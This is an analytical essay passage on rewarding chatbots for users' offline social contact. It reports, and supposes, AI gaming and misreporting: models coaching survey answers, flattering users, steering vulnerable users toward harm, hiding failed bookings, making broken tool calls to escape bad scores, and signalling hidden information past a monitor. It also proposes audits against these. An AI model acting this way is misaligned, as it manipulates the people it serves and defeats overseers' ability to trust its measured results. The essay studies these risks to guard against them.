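If the reward includes a fixed weight on contact, more contact always earns more reward. At a high enough weight, the chatbot will give a worse answer about sofas if that gets the user to call their brother. The developer can instead set a limit, training for helpfulness and requiring only that contact not fall by more than, say, 0.1 day a week relative to a control group. If a version breaks the limit, the developer increases the weight on contact in the next round of training, and if contact is safely within the limit, the weight can fall to zero.

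A limit fits the evidence better, since researchers have more reason to think that chatbots can reduce contact than that training can increase it. It is also easier to justify to a user who never asked for help with her social life. But a developer that only wants to prevent harm might never find out whether a chatbot could help.

A limit can also be too easy to pass if a version fails only when contact falls by a statistically significant amount, because a small test can miss a real fall. Suppose a test with 580 users per version finds that contact fell by 0.02 day, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.21. The fall isn't statistically significant, so a careless developer would release the new version. But the data are compatible with a fall more than twice the limit of 0.1 day. The version should pass only if the whole interval lies above −0.1. With the same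 measured fall, that would take about 4,800 users per version if contact has a standard deviation of two days.

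## How a model can learn to coach users' reports

Training responds to recorded contact, whether a developer uses it as a reward or as a limit, and recorded contact can rise while users' social lives stay the same. Report coaching is any influence by the model that improves a user's recorded contact without improving the actual contact, even if the user never lies.

### Car dealers and hospitals

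People also coach survey answers. Car manufacturers tie bonuses to customer survey scores, so salespeople in the United States often tell buyers that anything below full marks counts as a failure.

Hospitals have a similar motive. After a stay, many American patients receive a survey called HCAHPS, which asks questions such as how often nurses listened carefully to them. According to HHS, the US health department, more than 4,400 hospitals take part and nearly two million patients complete the survey each year. The results are public and, as Kovanda explains in *What is HCAHPS?*, they also affect how much Medicare pays each hospital. A hospital can therefore gain by getting patients to give better answers without improving their care.

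The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the survey, forbids this. Its *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) bars hospitals from influencing patients about the survey. The version of the rules in Fields Research's *Roles and Responsibilities* more specifically bars hospitals from using the survey's wording or answer choices when communicating with patients. If a nurse tells every patient "I always want to listen carefully to you," the answer "always" will come to mind more easily a week later. The rules suggest that CMS takes coaching seriously, but they don't show how common it is.

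A chatbot has far more opportunity than a nurse to coach a person's survey answers, because it may talk to that person every day, including the day of the survey.

### Why no intent is needed

The nurse in this example might know what she is doing, but a chatbot can end up coaching users without a plan, even if it has no information about the survey. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot's Sunday conversations will end in many slightly different ways. Some endings happen to mention the nicest moments of the user's week. If users who have just read one of these endings report slightly more contact, those replies get slightly more reward, and training makes similar endings more common. The next round contains more of them, including some that go further, and the process repeats.

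In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say an AI system has an "instrumental goal" to cause an outcome if it can do so and the outcome raises its reward. This definition of the problem doesn't depend on intent. They note that competence often comes before comprehension, but leave open whether a system would need advanced reasoning to act on such a goal.

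They analyze such problems by drawing the paths from a system's actions to its reward. With a contact signal, there are two:

message → user's life → answer or sensor reading → reward

message → answer or sensor reading → reward

The developer wants the chatbot to increase the reward through the first path, but the reward is the same whichever path produced it. Everitt and colleagues show that a system can increase its reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from the system's actions to the reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that a system will act on one. Here it rules out very little, because the chatbot talks to the same person who fills in the questionnaire.

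Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. They illustrate the second kind with a grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can also attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and it earns the most by doing so and then walking to the goal area. In a contact survey, the reward depends on the user's answer, as it depends on the camera in the grid world. If the chatbot persuades her that waving to a neighbor counts as company, it changes how she translates her week into an answer.

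Other kinds of coaching exploit an existing flaw in the measure without changing it, such as a microphone's tendency to count the radio as conversation. Researchers usually call this gaming. A developer can reduce it with a better microphone, but tampering can make even a good questionnaire unreliable.

Everitt and colleagues discuss one solution, basing the reward on what the system believes about the world instead of on its latest observation. That works in the grid world because the agent observed where the real diamonds were before it covered the lens. It can't work if no observation ever reveals the truth, and a chatbot is close to that position when its only information about a user's dinner is what she tells it.

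### When users change their standards

A user can also give an accurate answer that reflects the chatbot's influence. Most training methods assume people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens without that assumption. In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. But its training rewards her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied.

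The same could happen with social contact. A user might sign up because she wants to see her friends every week, then stop feeling lonely after the chatbot has spent months telling her that quiet weeks are fine. Her loneliness score would be the same whether she had come to accept a life that suits her or the chatbot had talked her out of something she needed.

A developer could judge the result by what the user wanted at the start, but this would ignore any sensible change of mind. Judging by what the user wants at the end rewards the chatbot for changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most careful rule they propose allows only behavior that every possible version of the user would prefer to having no AI at all, and in some of their examples only doing nothing passes.

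The length of the time window also matters. In another example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The AI loses 100 points the first time. After that Bob is a believer, and the AI gains 100 points each time, so its total is positive from the third step onward. A shorter window would remove that incentive, but it can favor tricks whose harm comes later, such as clickbait. With a one-week window, a chatbot has little to gain from slowly changing what a user expects of her social life, but it can still gain from cheering her up ten minutes before the survey.

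### Six ways to raise the score

Cheering the user up before a survey is probably the easiest way to influence her answers. Suppose she writes that her week was a bit flat, and the chatbot replies, "You finished your essay, you fixed the tap, and your niece sent you a drawing. I'd call that a lovely week!" The survey then asks how often she has felt left out. Everything the chatbot wrote is true, and it would be ordinary kindness if no survey followed. Cheering her up mostly affects loneliness scales and ratings of how pleasant an interaction was. Counts should be harder to influence, although her mood could still affect a vague one, such as how many friends she could call for help.

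The chatbot can raise a user's count by broadening what he treats as contact. For example, a user writes that he saw nobody today, and the chatbot replies, "What about the man at the pharmacy? And you waved to your neighbor, so that's two people." At the next diary prompt, he reports two interactions instead of none. This coaching can also inflate weekly counts like the Duke items, but not sensor data. Some reminders would make the data more accurate, because people forget real conversations. But the reward favors reminders that add people over ones that correct an overcount.

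The chatbot can also make users feel that they owe it a good answer. For example, a companion might write the day before the survey, "I've loved watching you get out more. I hope tomorrow's answers show how far we've come!" Such a message can affect any self-report, especially answers about whether the user saw people because of the app's advice. It resembles the car salesperson's request, but comes from a companion the user may talk to every night.

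Some activities register on sensors as social contact without providing any. If a user complains that her apartment is too quiet, the chatbot might suggest, "Put a talk show on while you cook. It's nice to have voices around." A microphone that counts any nearby speech would then record an hour of conversation. "Practice your presentation out loud" could trigger a detector that requires the user's own voice, and "Take the train instead of driving" would put her near other people's Bluetooth devices. Someone reading the conversations would be unlikely to object, because the advice is reasonable.

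A chatbot can also push people into real meetings that do them no good. A user says her ex wants to see her, but she would rather not go. "It's only a coffee," the chatbot replies, "and you haven't seen anyone since Thursday." She goes and comes home upset. Questionnaires, diary prompts and sensors can record the meeting correctly, so counting contact more accurately wouldn't help. A loneliness scale or a question about how the meeting felt might reveal the problem, but the chatbot can influence those answers too.

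The last way is to let users with poor scores leave, as the isolated users did when a chatbot cut their late-night conversations short. One of them might write three paragraphs about his day and get only "That sounds tough. Sleep well!" in reply. If he stops writing after a few nights of this, the average rises on every instrument because it no longer includes his scores.

Something similar happened at Cursor, which makes AI coding software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its Composer model on real users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The team originally discarded any example in which Composer made a broken call to a tool, such as one for reading files, so those examples never received a bad score. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed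 this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. If a developer scored a chatbot only on conversations that mention other people, the chatbot might similarly learn to avoid the subject with users who were likely to have a lonely week.

### Four to one

Suppose that encouraging users to see people raises their contact by 0.04 SD, the size of the difference in social health between the warm and cold chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and that the survey detects all of it. Suppose also that coaching raises the survey answer by 0.15 SD without affecting contact. The ratio of the two gains is:

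0.15 / 0.04 = 3.75

The reward then favors coaching almost four to one. Giving contact more weight in training wouldn't help, because it would multiply both gains by the same factor.

The 0.15 is invented, but it isn't unreasonably large. The app that Elmer and colleagues tested raised reports of seeking support by 0.24 SD, though some of that increase may have come from a wish to please. The effect of encouragement might also be larger than 0.04 SD, but it would have to be almost four times as large to match coaching in this example.

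The gain from coaching is also easier to detect. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting it takes about 700 users per group, compared with about 9,800 for the gain from encouragement. A test with 2,000 users per group would detect the gain from coaching almost every time and the gain from encouragement about one time in four. A developer that keeps whichever changes show a clear benefit would therefore mostly keep the ones that produce coaching.

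Coaching can earn more reward than encouragement even if it reduces contact. For example, users might feel so content after their Sunday conversation that they see fewer people, and contact falls by 0.10 SD. Even if their answers reflect that fall, reported contact would rise by 0.05 SD, slightly more than with encouragement.

### Training on simulated thumbs-up

No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on its users' reports of offline contact. The closest evidence comes from training on users' ratings. The most detailed study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

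In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, and repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned to do |
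|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A risky act by the user, which always went well | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree even with extreme views |

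Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of its action advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

Action advice is the most relevant setting for a contact signal, because the reward depended on what the user did between messages. Simulated users asked whether to try something for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. After the chatbot replied, another model estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the simulation chose the outcome at random using that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training greatly increased the share of users who went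 ahead. The chatbot had learned to steer simulated users' actions because this improved later ratings, and the same process could teach a chatbot rewarded for social contact to push users to meet an ex for coffee.

This result also supports the case for training on contact, because it suggests that training can find replies that change what people do later. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful acts to lead to higher ratings so consistently.

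### Targeting 2% of users

In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the mix of users so that only a vulnerable minority rated harmful encouragement highly. The chatbot saw notes about each user, and the notes on vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

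The chatbot could also learn from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In a version where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to treat the two groups differently based on color, and learned this faster than it had from notes about character. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to rely on how the conversation developed and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

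In a contact survey, the vulnerable users might be those who readily accept that a wave counts as company. If they made up 2% of users, a developer who read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from this group.

### Fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two main ways to prevent this behavior. One was to mix in standard safety training data. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting, but it scored better on standard safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

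The other was to have OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four filter versions was clearly the best. With the filter in place, the booking chatbot learned to stop lying about bookings and steer users away from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. The filter often missed this, even though its input included the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. A filter against report coaching could similarly remove "Please give us a good score" but leave the cheerful summary of the week.

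When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it doesn't establish whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

The study doesn't establish that training on a weekly survey would teach a model the same tricks. Its users were language models, and the researchers chose settings where they expected harmful replies to be rewarded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, but they too are small by today's standards. The main experiments covered only one or two replies per conversation. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much further.

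### More models, same kind of users

Larger models don't reliably behave better. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of the settings, in which half the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in action advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

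Further tests traced the reversal to differences between the settings. In therapy talk, the model played a therapist and had explicit notes about the user's weaknesses. In the other two settings, it was a general assistant and had to infer those weaknesses from how the user wrote. A general chatbot with a contact survey would be more like the action advice setting, where the problem got worse with model size.

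Eshuijs and colleagues also used a training method that compares five replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only what a model already tends to write. Williams and colleagues had picked the best 10 of 160 conversations, which let rare harmful replies into the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues think that comparing only five replies makes a model's earlier safety training more likely to keep working. That would probably do little to prevent report coaching, because no safety training teaches a model to avoid telling users that their week went well.

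All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the users were again simulated. Models can also learn to exploit the simulation. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users, reports that training with very predictable simulated users led to high scores that hid a loss of robustness. Some of the manipulation in the two chatbot studies may therefore work on language models but not on people. Real users might be harder to influence, or they might be easier to influence because they can grow fond of a chatbot.

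### What happened with real users

Training on real users' reactions has produced milder versions of the same problem. When Meta trained on heart emoji, Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a small weight on hearts, and to 2.8% with a larger one. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The researchers saw no reward hacking at the smaller weight, even though goodbyes had nearly tripled. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) responds to this problem by predicting several user behaviors over different periods, which makes it easier to see which one a model is exploiting.

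OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is the best-known case. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also found that the model's memory of users sometimes made the flattery worse. Memory would also help a chatbot coach reports, since it can't remind someone of the man at the pharmacy without a record of him.

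OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage replies that please people only briefly. But if users report their own satisfaction, a chatbot that talks to them every day can influence those long-term reports too.

One version of Meta's social chatbots scored well with its reward model but did not increase engagement. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had fitted the chatbot too closely to the reward model, and they now aim to keep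 the rate on real users' conversations below 65%. They could see the failure because Meta's logs recorded how much people used the chatbots. A developer that trains on users' reports of contact may have no other record of that contact.

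## Checking whether contact improved or only the reports

A developer can make it harder for the chatbot to coach users on what to report, and can keep a second record to compare with their reports. No single safeguard is enough, because each leaves the chatbot some way to raise the score without improving contact.

### Before the survey goes out

The developer should start by having someone else run the survey. American hospitals that use a survey company already do this. According to CMS, the hospital supplies a list of discharged patients, and the company draws the sample, surveys the patients and submits the results. A chatbot developer could similarly give a research firm a list of everyone it assigned to each version, including people who have since deleted the app, and let the firm choose whom to ask. This would keep the chatbot from asking the questions itself and the developer from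 quietly leaving out unhappy users. Some users may also find it easier to tell a stranger than a companion chatbot that they saw nobody. But the firm needs users' email addresses, and the developer is still its client.

A separate survey firm doesn't stop the chatbot from influencing people before the survey arrives. As Fields Research restates the hospital rules on this, staff may do things meant to care for patients or promote their well-being, but not things primarily meant to influence their answers. Judging actions by their purpose works for a nurse but helps little with a chatbot, which can learn to influence answers by summing up a user's week cheerfully, without having any purpose.

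The developer should also hide the survey from the model by leaving the questions, invitations and answers out of its prompts, its memory of users and its training text, and by sending each survey on a random day. If the survey always comes on Sunday evening, training can reinforce ending Sunday conversations cheerfully. If it comes on one random day in every 28, most of those conversations have no survey after them. However, a chatbot that is cheerful every day would still be cheerful just before the survey, and users can reveal the timing by mentioning that they just got another questionnaire.

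Varying the survey questions makes it harder for the chatbot to change what users count as contact. One survey could ask on how many days the user shared a meal with someone, and another could ask how many people she talked to for at least five minutes yesterday. Neither question counts waving to a neighbor, even if the user has learned to think of that as contact. Different questions produce different averages, so the firm has to give both groups the same mix. Varying the questions does little to stop users from overreporting contact because they are in a good mood or want to please.

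### Searching the conversations

Once the new version is running, software can search its conversations for mentions of surveys, tallies of the people a user has met, and flattering summaries of the user's week. Ordinary chatbots write such things too, so the rate matters more than any one example. If these tallies appear three times as often in the new version's conversations as in the old version's, someone should read the conversations that contain them.

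Automated graders can be unreliable at detecting coaching messages. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the grader looked for replies that could weaken users' control over their own judgments. It sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, and it treated replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best." A coaching message with the right disclaimer might therefore pass.

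Coaching can also happen through tone, which is hard to search for. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a Google language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was listed as English instead of Welsh. The monitor almost never flagged this. The penalty may not have caused the signaling, because the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

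The developer should use the search to find problems and keep it out of the reward, because training against a weak monitor can favor whatever the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with weak antibiotics.

Finding coaching in the conversations doesn't show whether it worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often a model behaves manipulatively and whether people's beliefs and behavior change. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. A developer should likewise measure both the frequency of coaching and its effect, since one may not predict the other.

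### A measure that training never uses

To find out whether contact rose, the developer needs a held-out measure, one it never uses in training. For example, it could train on a questionnaire and check the result by paying two thousand volunteers to wear a watch that detects their own voice. The usual training charts can't replace this measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that they can show the reward rising and the model staying within a set distance of the original even while the model exploits the reward. Developers often skip the separate evaluation or run it only at the end.

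Experiments on text show that reported improvement can diverge widely from actual improvement. In one training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's rating from its own AI judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a separate evaluator fell from 803 to 502.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using a weak AI grader to check each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same criteria but played no part in training. The training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria newly credited by the weak grader at the start of training and 65% by the end. When a stronger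 grader was used in training, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger grader still missed a decline in answer quality. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without the criteria preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

A second questionnaire would be a poor check on the first, since one cheerful message can raise the answers to both. A sensor is better because it mostly fails for different reasons, though a morning in a busy café could raise both the sensor reading and the questionnaire answers.

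### A group that keeps the old model

The developer should also keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model, so that holidays and flu affect both groups alike. But if the new model both increases contact and coaches users to report more of it, the difference in survey answers estimates the combined effect, so the developer still needs the held-out measure to separate the two. The old model may also coach users. If the developer has rewarded reported contact for a year, comparing this month's model with last month's shows only the coaching added since last month. The cleanest comparison is with a model that was never trained on this reward, but that model gets out of date, and the developer can't fairly withhold improvements for long from the users assigned to it.

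### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 users to a new model and 1,000 to the old one as a control group. After a month, reported contact is 0.20 SD higher in the new group, but a held-out sensor measure is only 0.02 SD higher. The developer should expect a smaller rise in the sensor measure because it is less accurate than the survey, but must work out how much smaller.

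That depends on how closely each measure tracks true contact. Say the squared correlation with true contact is 0.6 for the survey and 0.3 for the sensor. Nobody observes true contact perfectly, so these figures would have to come from a small group of volunteers with much more thorough recording. As with reliability, each measure shows the true effect multiplied by the square root of its figure:

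true effect implied by the survey = 0.20/√0.6 ≈ 0.26 SD

expected rise in the sensor measure = 0.26 × √0.3 ≈ 0.14 SD

shortfall = 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12 SD

With 1,000 users per group, each measured difference has a standard error of √(2/1000), or about 0.045 SD. The expected rise is about 0.71 times the survey difference, so its standard error is about 0.032 SD. If the errors are independent:

standard error of the shortfall = √(0.045² + 0.032²) ≈ 0.055 SD

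The shortfall is about 2.2 times its standard error. If both measures had risen in proportion, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 3% of the time. These figures assume that different people supply the survey and sensor data, which makes the errors independent. If the same people supply both and one group happens to include more sociable people, both measures rise in that group. Part of the error then cancels, and the shortfall is about 2.9 times its standard error.

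If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is about 0.01 to 0.23 SD. Coaching could therefore explain all of the reported rise or very little of it. A repeat study with 1,600 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of this size.

There are also innocent explanations:

- Users phoned their relatives more, which the survey counts but the sensor misses.
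- Users began to remember short conversations they used to forget, so their reports became more accurate.
- Users went out more but left the device at home, or met friends in places too loud for it.
- The figure of 0.3 is wrong for these users, or it describes differences between people and not changes within one person. If it were 0.1, the expected rise would be only 0.08 SD, and chance could easily explain the gap.

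The developer can check most of these explanations. It can ask users about calls and visits separately, compare how long each group wore the device, and repeat the thorough recording with a few users of the new model. If the reported rise is all in phone calls, the sensor result is unsurprising. If the rise is all in visits and people wore the device as usual, coaching becomes the more likely explanation.

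### Giving no credit for influence on the answer

The developer could also try to train the model so that coaching earns no reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method for this. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if that part is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what it should be like. The method gives a model credit for the effects of its actions, except effects that pass through the delicate part.

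In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

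In a contact survey, the delicate part would be how a user judges her week when she answers, including her mood and what she counts as company. Suppose a reply gives her an extra 0.1 day of company and also makes her count more generously, so her answer rises from 3 days to 3.5. The path-specific reward is 3.1, the answer she would have given with the extra company but her old way of counting.

The developer observes the 3.5 and can estimate the 3 from a control group, but nobody observes the 3.1. To separate the change in contact from the change in counting, the developer needs a causal model of how replies affect each and how both affect the user's answers. It also needs a baseline policy, a trusted version of the chatbot that defines how she would otherwise have counted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these separate effects beyond a single step. Seeing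 friends may improve a user's mood, which changes both her next answer and whom she sees next. Randomizing replies reveals their total effect but not how much of it passed through each path.

The method also assumes that the delicate part is stable, meaning that a model with no incentive to manipulate it is unlikely to harm it by accident. The researchers tested this in a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. A warm chatbot may likewise cheer people up before a survey even if it isn't rewarded for it.

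*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in any one step, compared with a baseline policy. These limits would allow a system to slightly influence what users count as company. Applying them would still require measuring users' preferences and estimating how those would have changed anyway.

### Limiting how far ahead the model is rewarded

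MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, restricts planning instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later. With MONA, an action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast

A chatbot would therefore gain nothing by teaching a user in March that waving counts as company so that she reports more contact in April. It could still gain by writing a reply that misleads the overseer.

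Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three simplified settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then earned reward for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests. In the other two settings, MONA prevented the hidden signals in the loan applications and kept an agent in a small grid world from blocking a camera to collect a reward twice.

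Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world. In the original data, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent, which had a perfect overseer, never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the overseer with a trained model that could make mistakes. The best version still didn't cheat, but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agent may just have needed more training.

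MONA is an awkward fit for a contact signal because its main requirement is that the overseer's forecast not depend on what actually happens after the action, and measured contact is an actual outcome. When the researchers based the forecast on a frozen model's actual loan decisions, the hidden signals returned. A developer that followed MONA strictly would keep the contact data out of the reward and ask clinicians to predict whether a reply will help someone see people. The developer could show the clinicians results from finished trials, but the reward would then depend to some degree on outcomes.

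MONA also can't prevent single-step tricks, such as flattery or one cheerful message before a survey. In early 2025 its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the models of the time and recommended more monitoring first. Nobody appears to have tested MONA or path-specific objectives on real users' reports of contact.

### Did the algorithm learn or get lucky?

Even without coaching, a training algorithm can mistake noise for a pattern. Researchers can test for this by rerunning the algorithm many times on simulated data in which its actions have no effect. If it often appears to learn as much from the simulated data as it did from the real data, the original result may be luck.

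In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied this resampling test to the walking app HeartSteps. For each user, the algorithm repeatedly forecast whether a suggestion would increase walking. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the forecast was the same at least 90% of the time, as if the algorithm had learned what suited them. The researchers modeled each user's walking, removed any effect of the suggestions and reran the algorithm 500 times. About 20% of the reruns produced a more extreme count than 18, so the count alone is weak evidence of learning.

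Separating the forecasts by direction gave a clearer result. The algorithm had estimated that suggestions helped 17 of the 18 users, and no rerun produced as many such users. For 13 of the 18, the individual pattern was also unlikely to arise by chance. The algorithm appeared to make real use of users' locations and of how much their walking varied. Its apparent use of their engagement with the app was no greater than chance would produce, although the designers had expected it to help.

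*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of test on the toothbrushing app Oralytics, with data from 72 people in 16 kinds of situation. The reruns supported the conclusion that evening messages helped people who had been brushing poorly and had received few messages. A morning trend for poor brushers looked convincing on a chart, but reruns that included no real effect produced very similar trends.

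A developer could run the same test on a small algorithm that decides when a chatbot suggests inviting someone along. Retraining a whole chatbot 500 times would cost far too much, but the developer could retrain it once or twice with the contact scores shuffled among users, so that the scores are unrelated to the replies. Mahmoud and colleagues cite evidence that models can improve substantially even when their rewards are spurious. An improvement after training on contact is therefore convincing only if it exceeds the improvement with shuffled scores.

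These tests have limits. The HeartSteps reruns assumed that the algorithm's own model of walking was correct, and they treated most of each user's circumstances as fixed. More importantly for a contact signal, the tests don't rule out coaching, because its effect on people's answers is real rather than noise. If cheerful messages reliably raise reported contact, an algorithm that learns to send them will pass the test.

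### Reward, release test or monitoring

A developer can use contact data to reward the chatbot for each user's contact, to test new versions before release, or to check on groups of users periodically. The table compares the three uses.

| Use | Pressure to game the measure | Privacy cost | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for each user | High: every training round favors whatever raises the score | High: the company links each person's contact to their conversations | Could in principle identify helpful replies, but one user's week is mostly noise |
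| Release test | Lower, but it grows with the number of versions the team tries | Moderate: some users share data for a month or so, and averages are enough | Shows whether one version does better than another, but not which replies matter |
| Periodic monitoring | Lowest, unless the team adjusts the model to improve the result | Low: new people each time, with noise added to their reports | Can reveal slow changes, but rarely which update caused them |

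A team that uses a release test repeatedly risks gaming it. Suppose the team tries 20 versions on 1,000 users each, compares them with one control group of the same size, and none of the versions affects contact. The best of the 20 will still beat the control group by about 0.06 SD on average through luck alone. That is more than the 0.04 SD difference between the warm and cold chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. If a few versions coach their users, the team will tend to choose one of those and build the next 20 from it, which has the same effect as training on the score, only more slowly. The team should test the winner again on new users and save the held-out measure for that second test.

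Using the held-out measure to decide when to stop training raises the same problem. A developer that always stops when the held-out score looks best is selecting on that score, so it needs another measure to find out how good the model really is. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a program that ends training when outside evaluations suggest that the model is exploiting its reward. On synthetic training curves, the program stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs early, compared with about 65% for a simpler rule based on how far training had progressed.

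A release test can also end too soon. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues from a theoretical model that a check on behavior before release can miss influence that builds through use. In the first month, a user might ignore a chatbot's ideas about what counts as company, then adopt them by the sixth. To catch this, the developer could keep the control group on the old model for six months and survey a new sample from each group every two months.

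Monitoring stays independent only while nobody has a reason to improve the contact figure. If managers earn bonuses for raising it, or engineers adjust the model until it rises, the figure becomes another target. The survey firm could keep the detailed results to itself and alert the developer only when contact falls below a limit they agreed on in advance.
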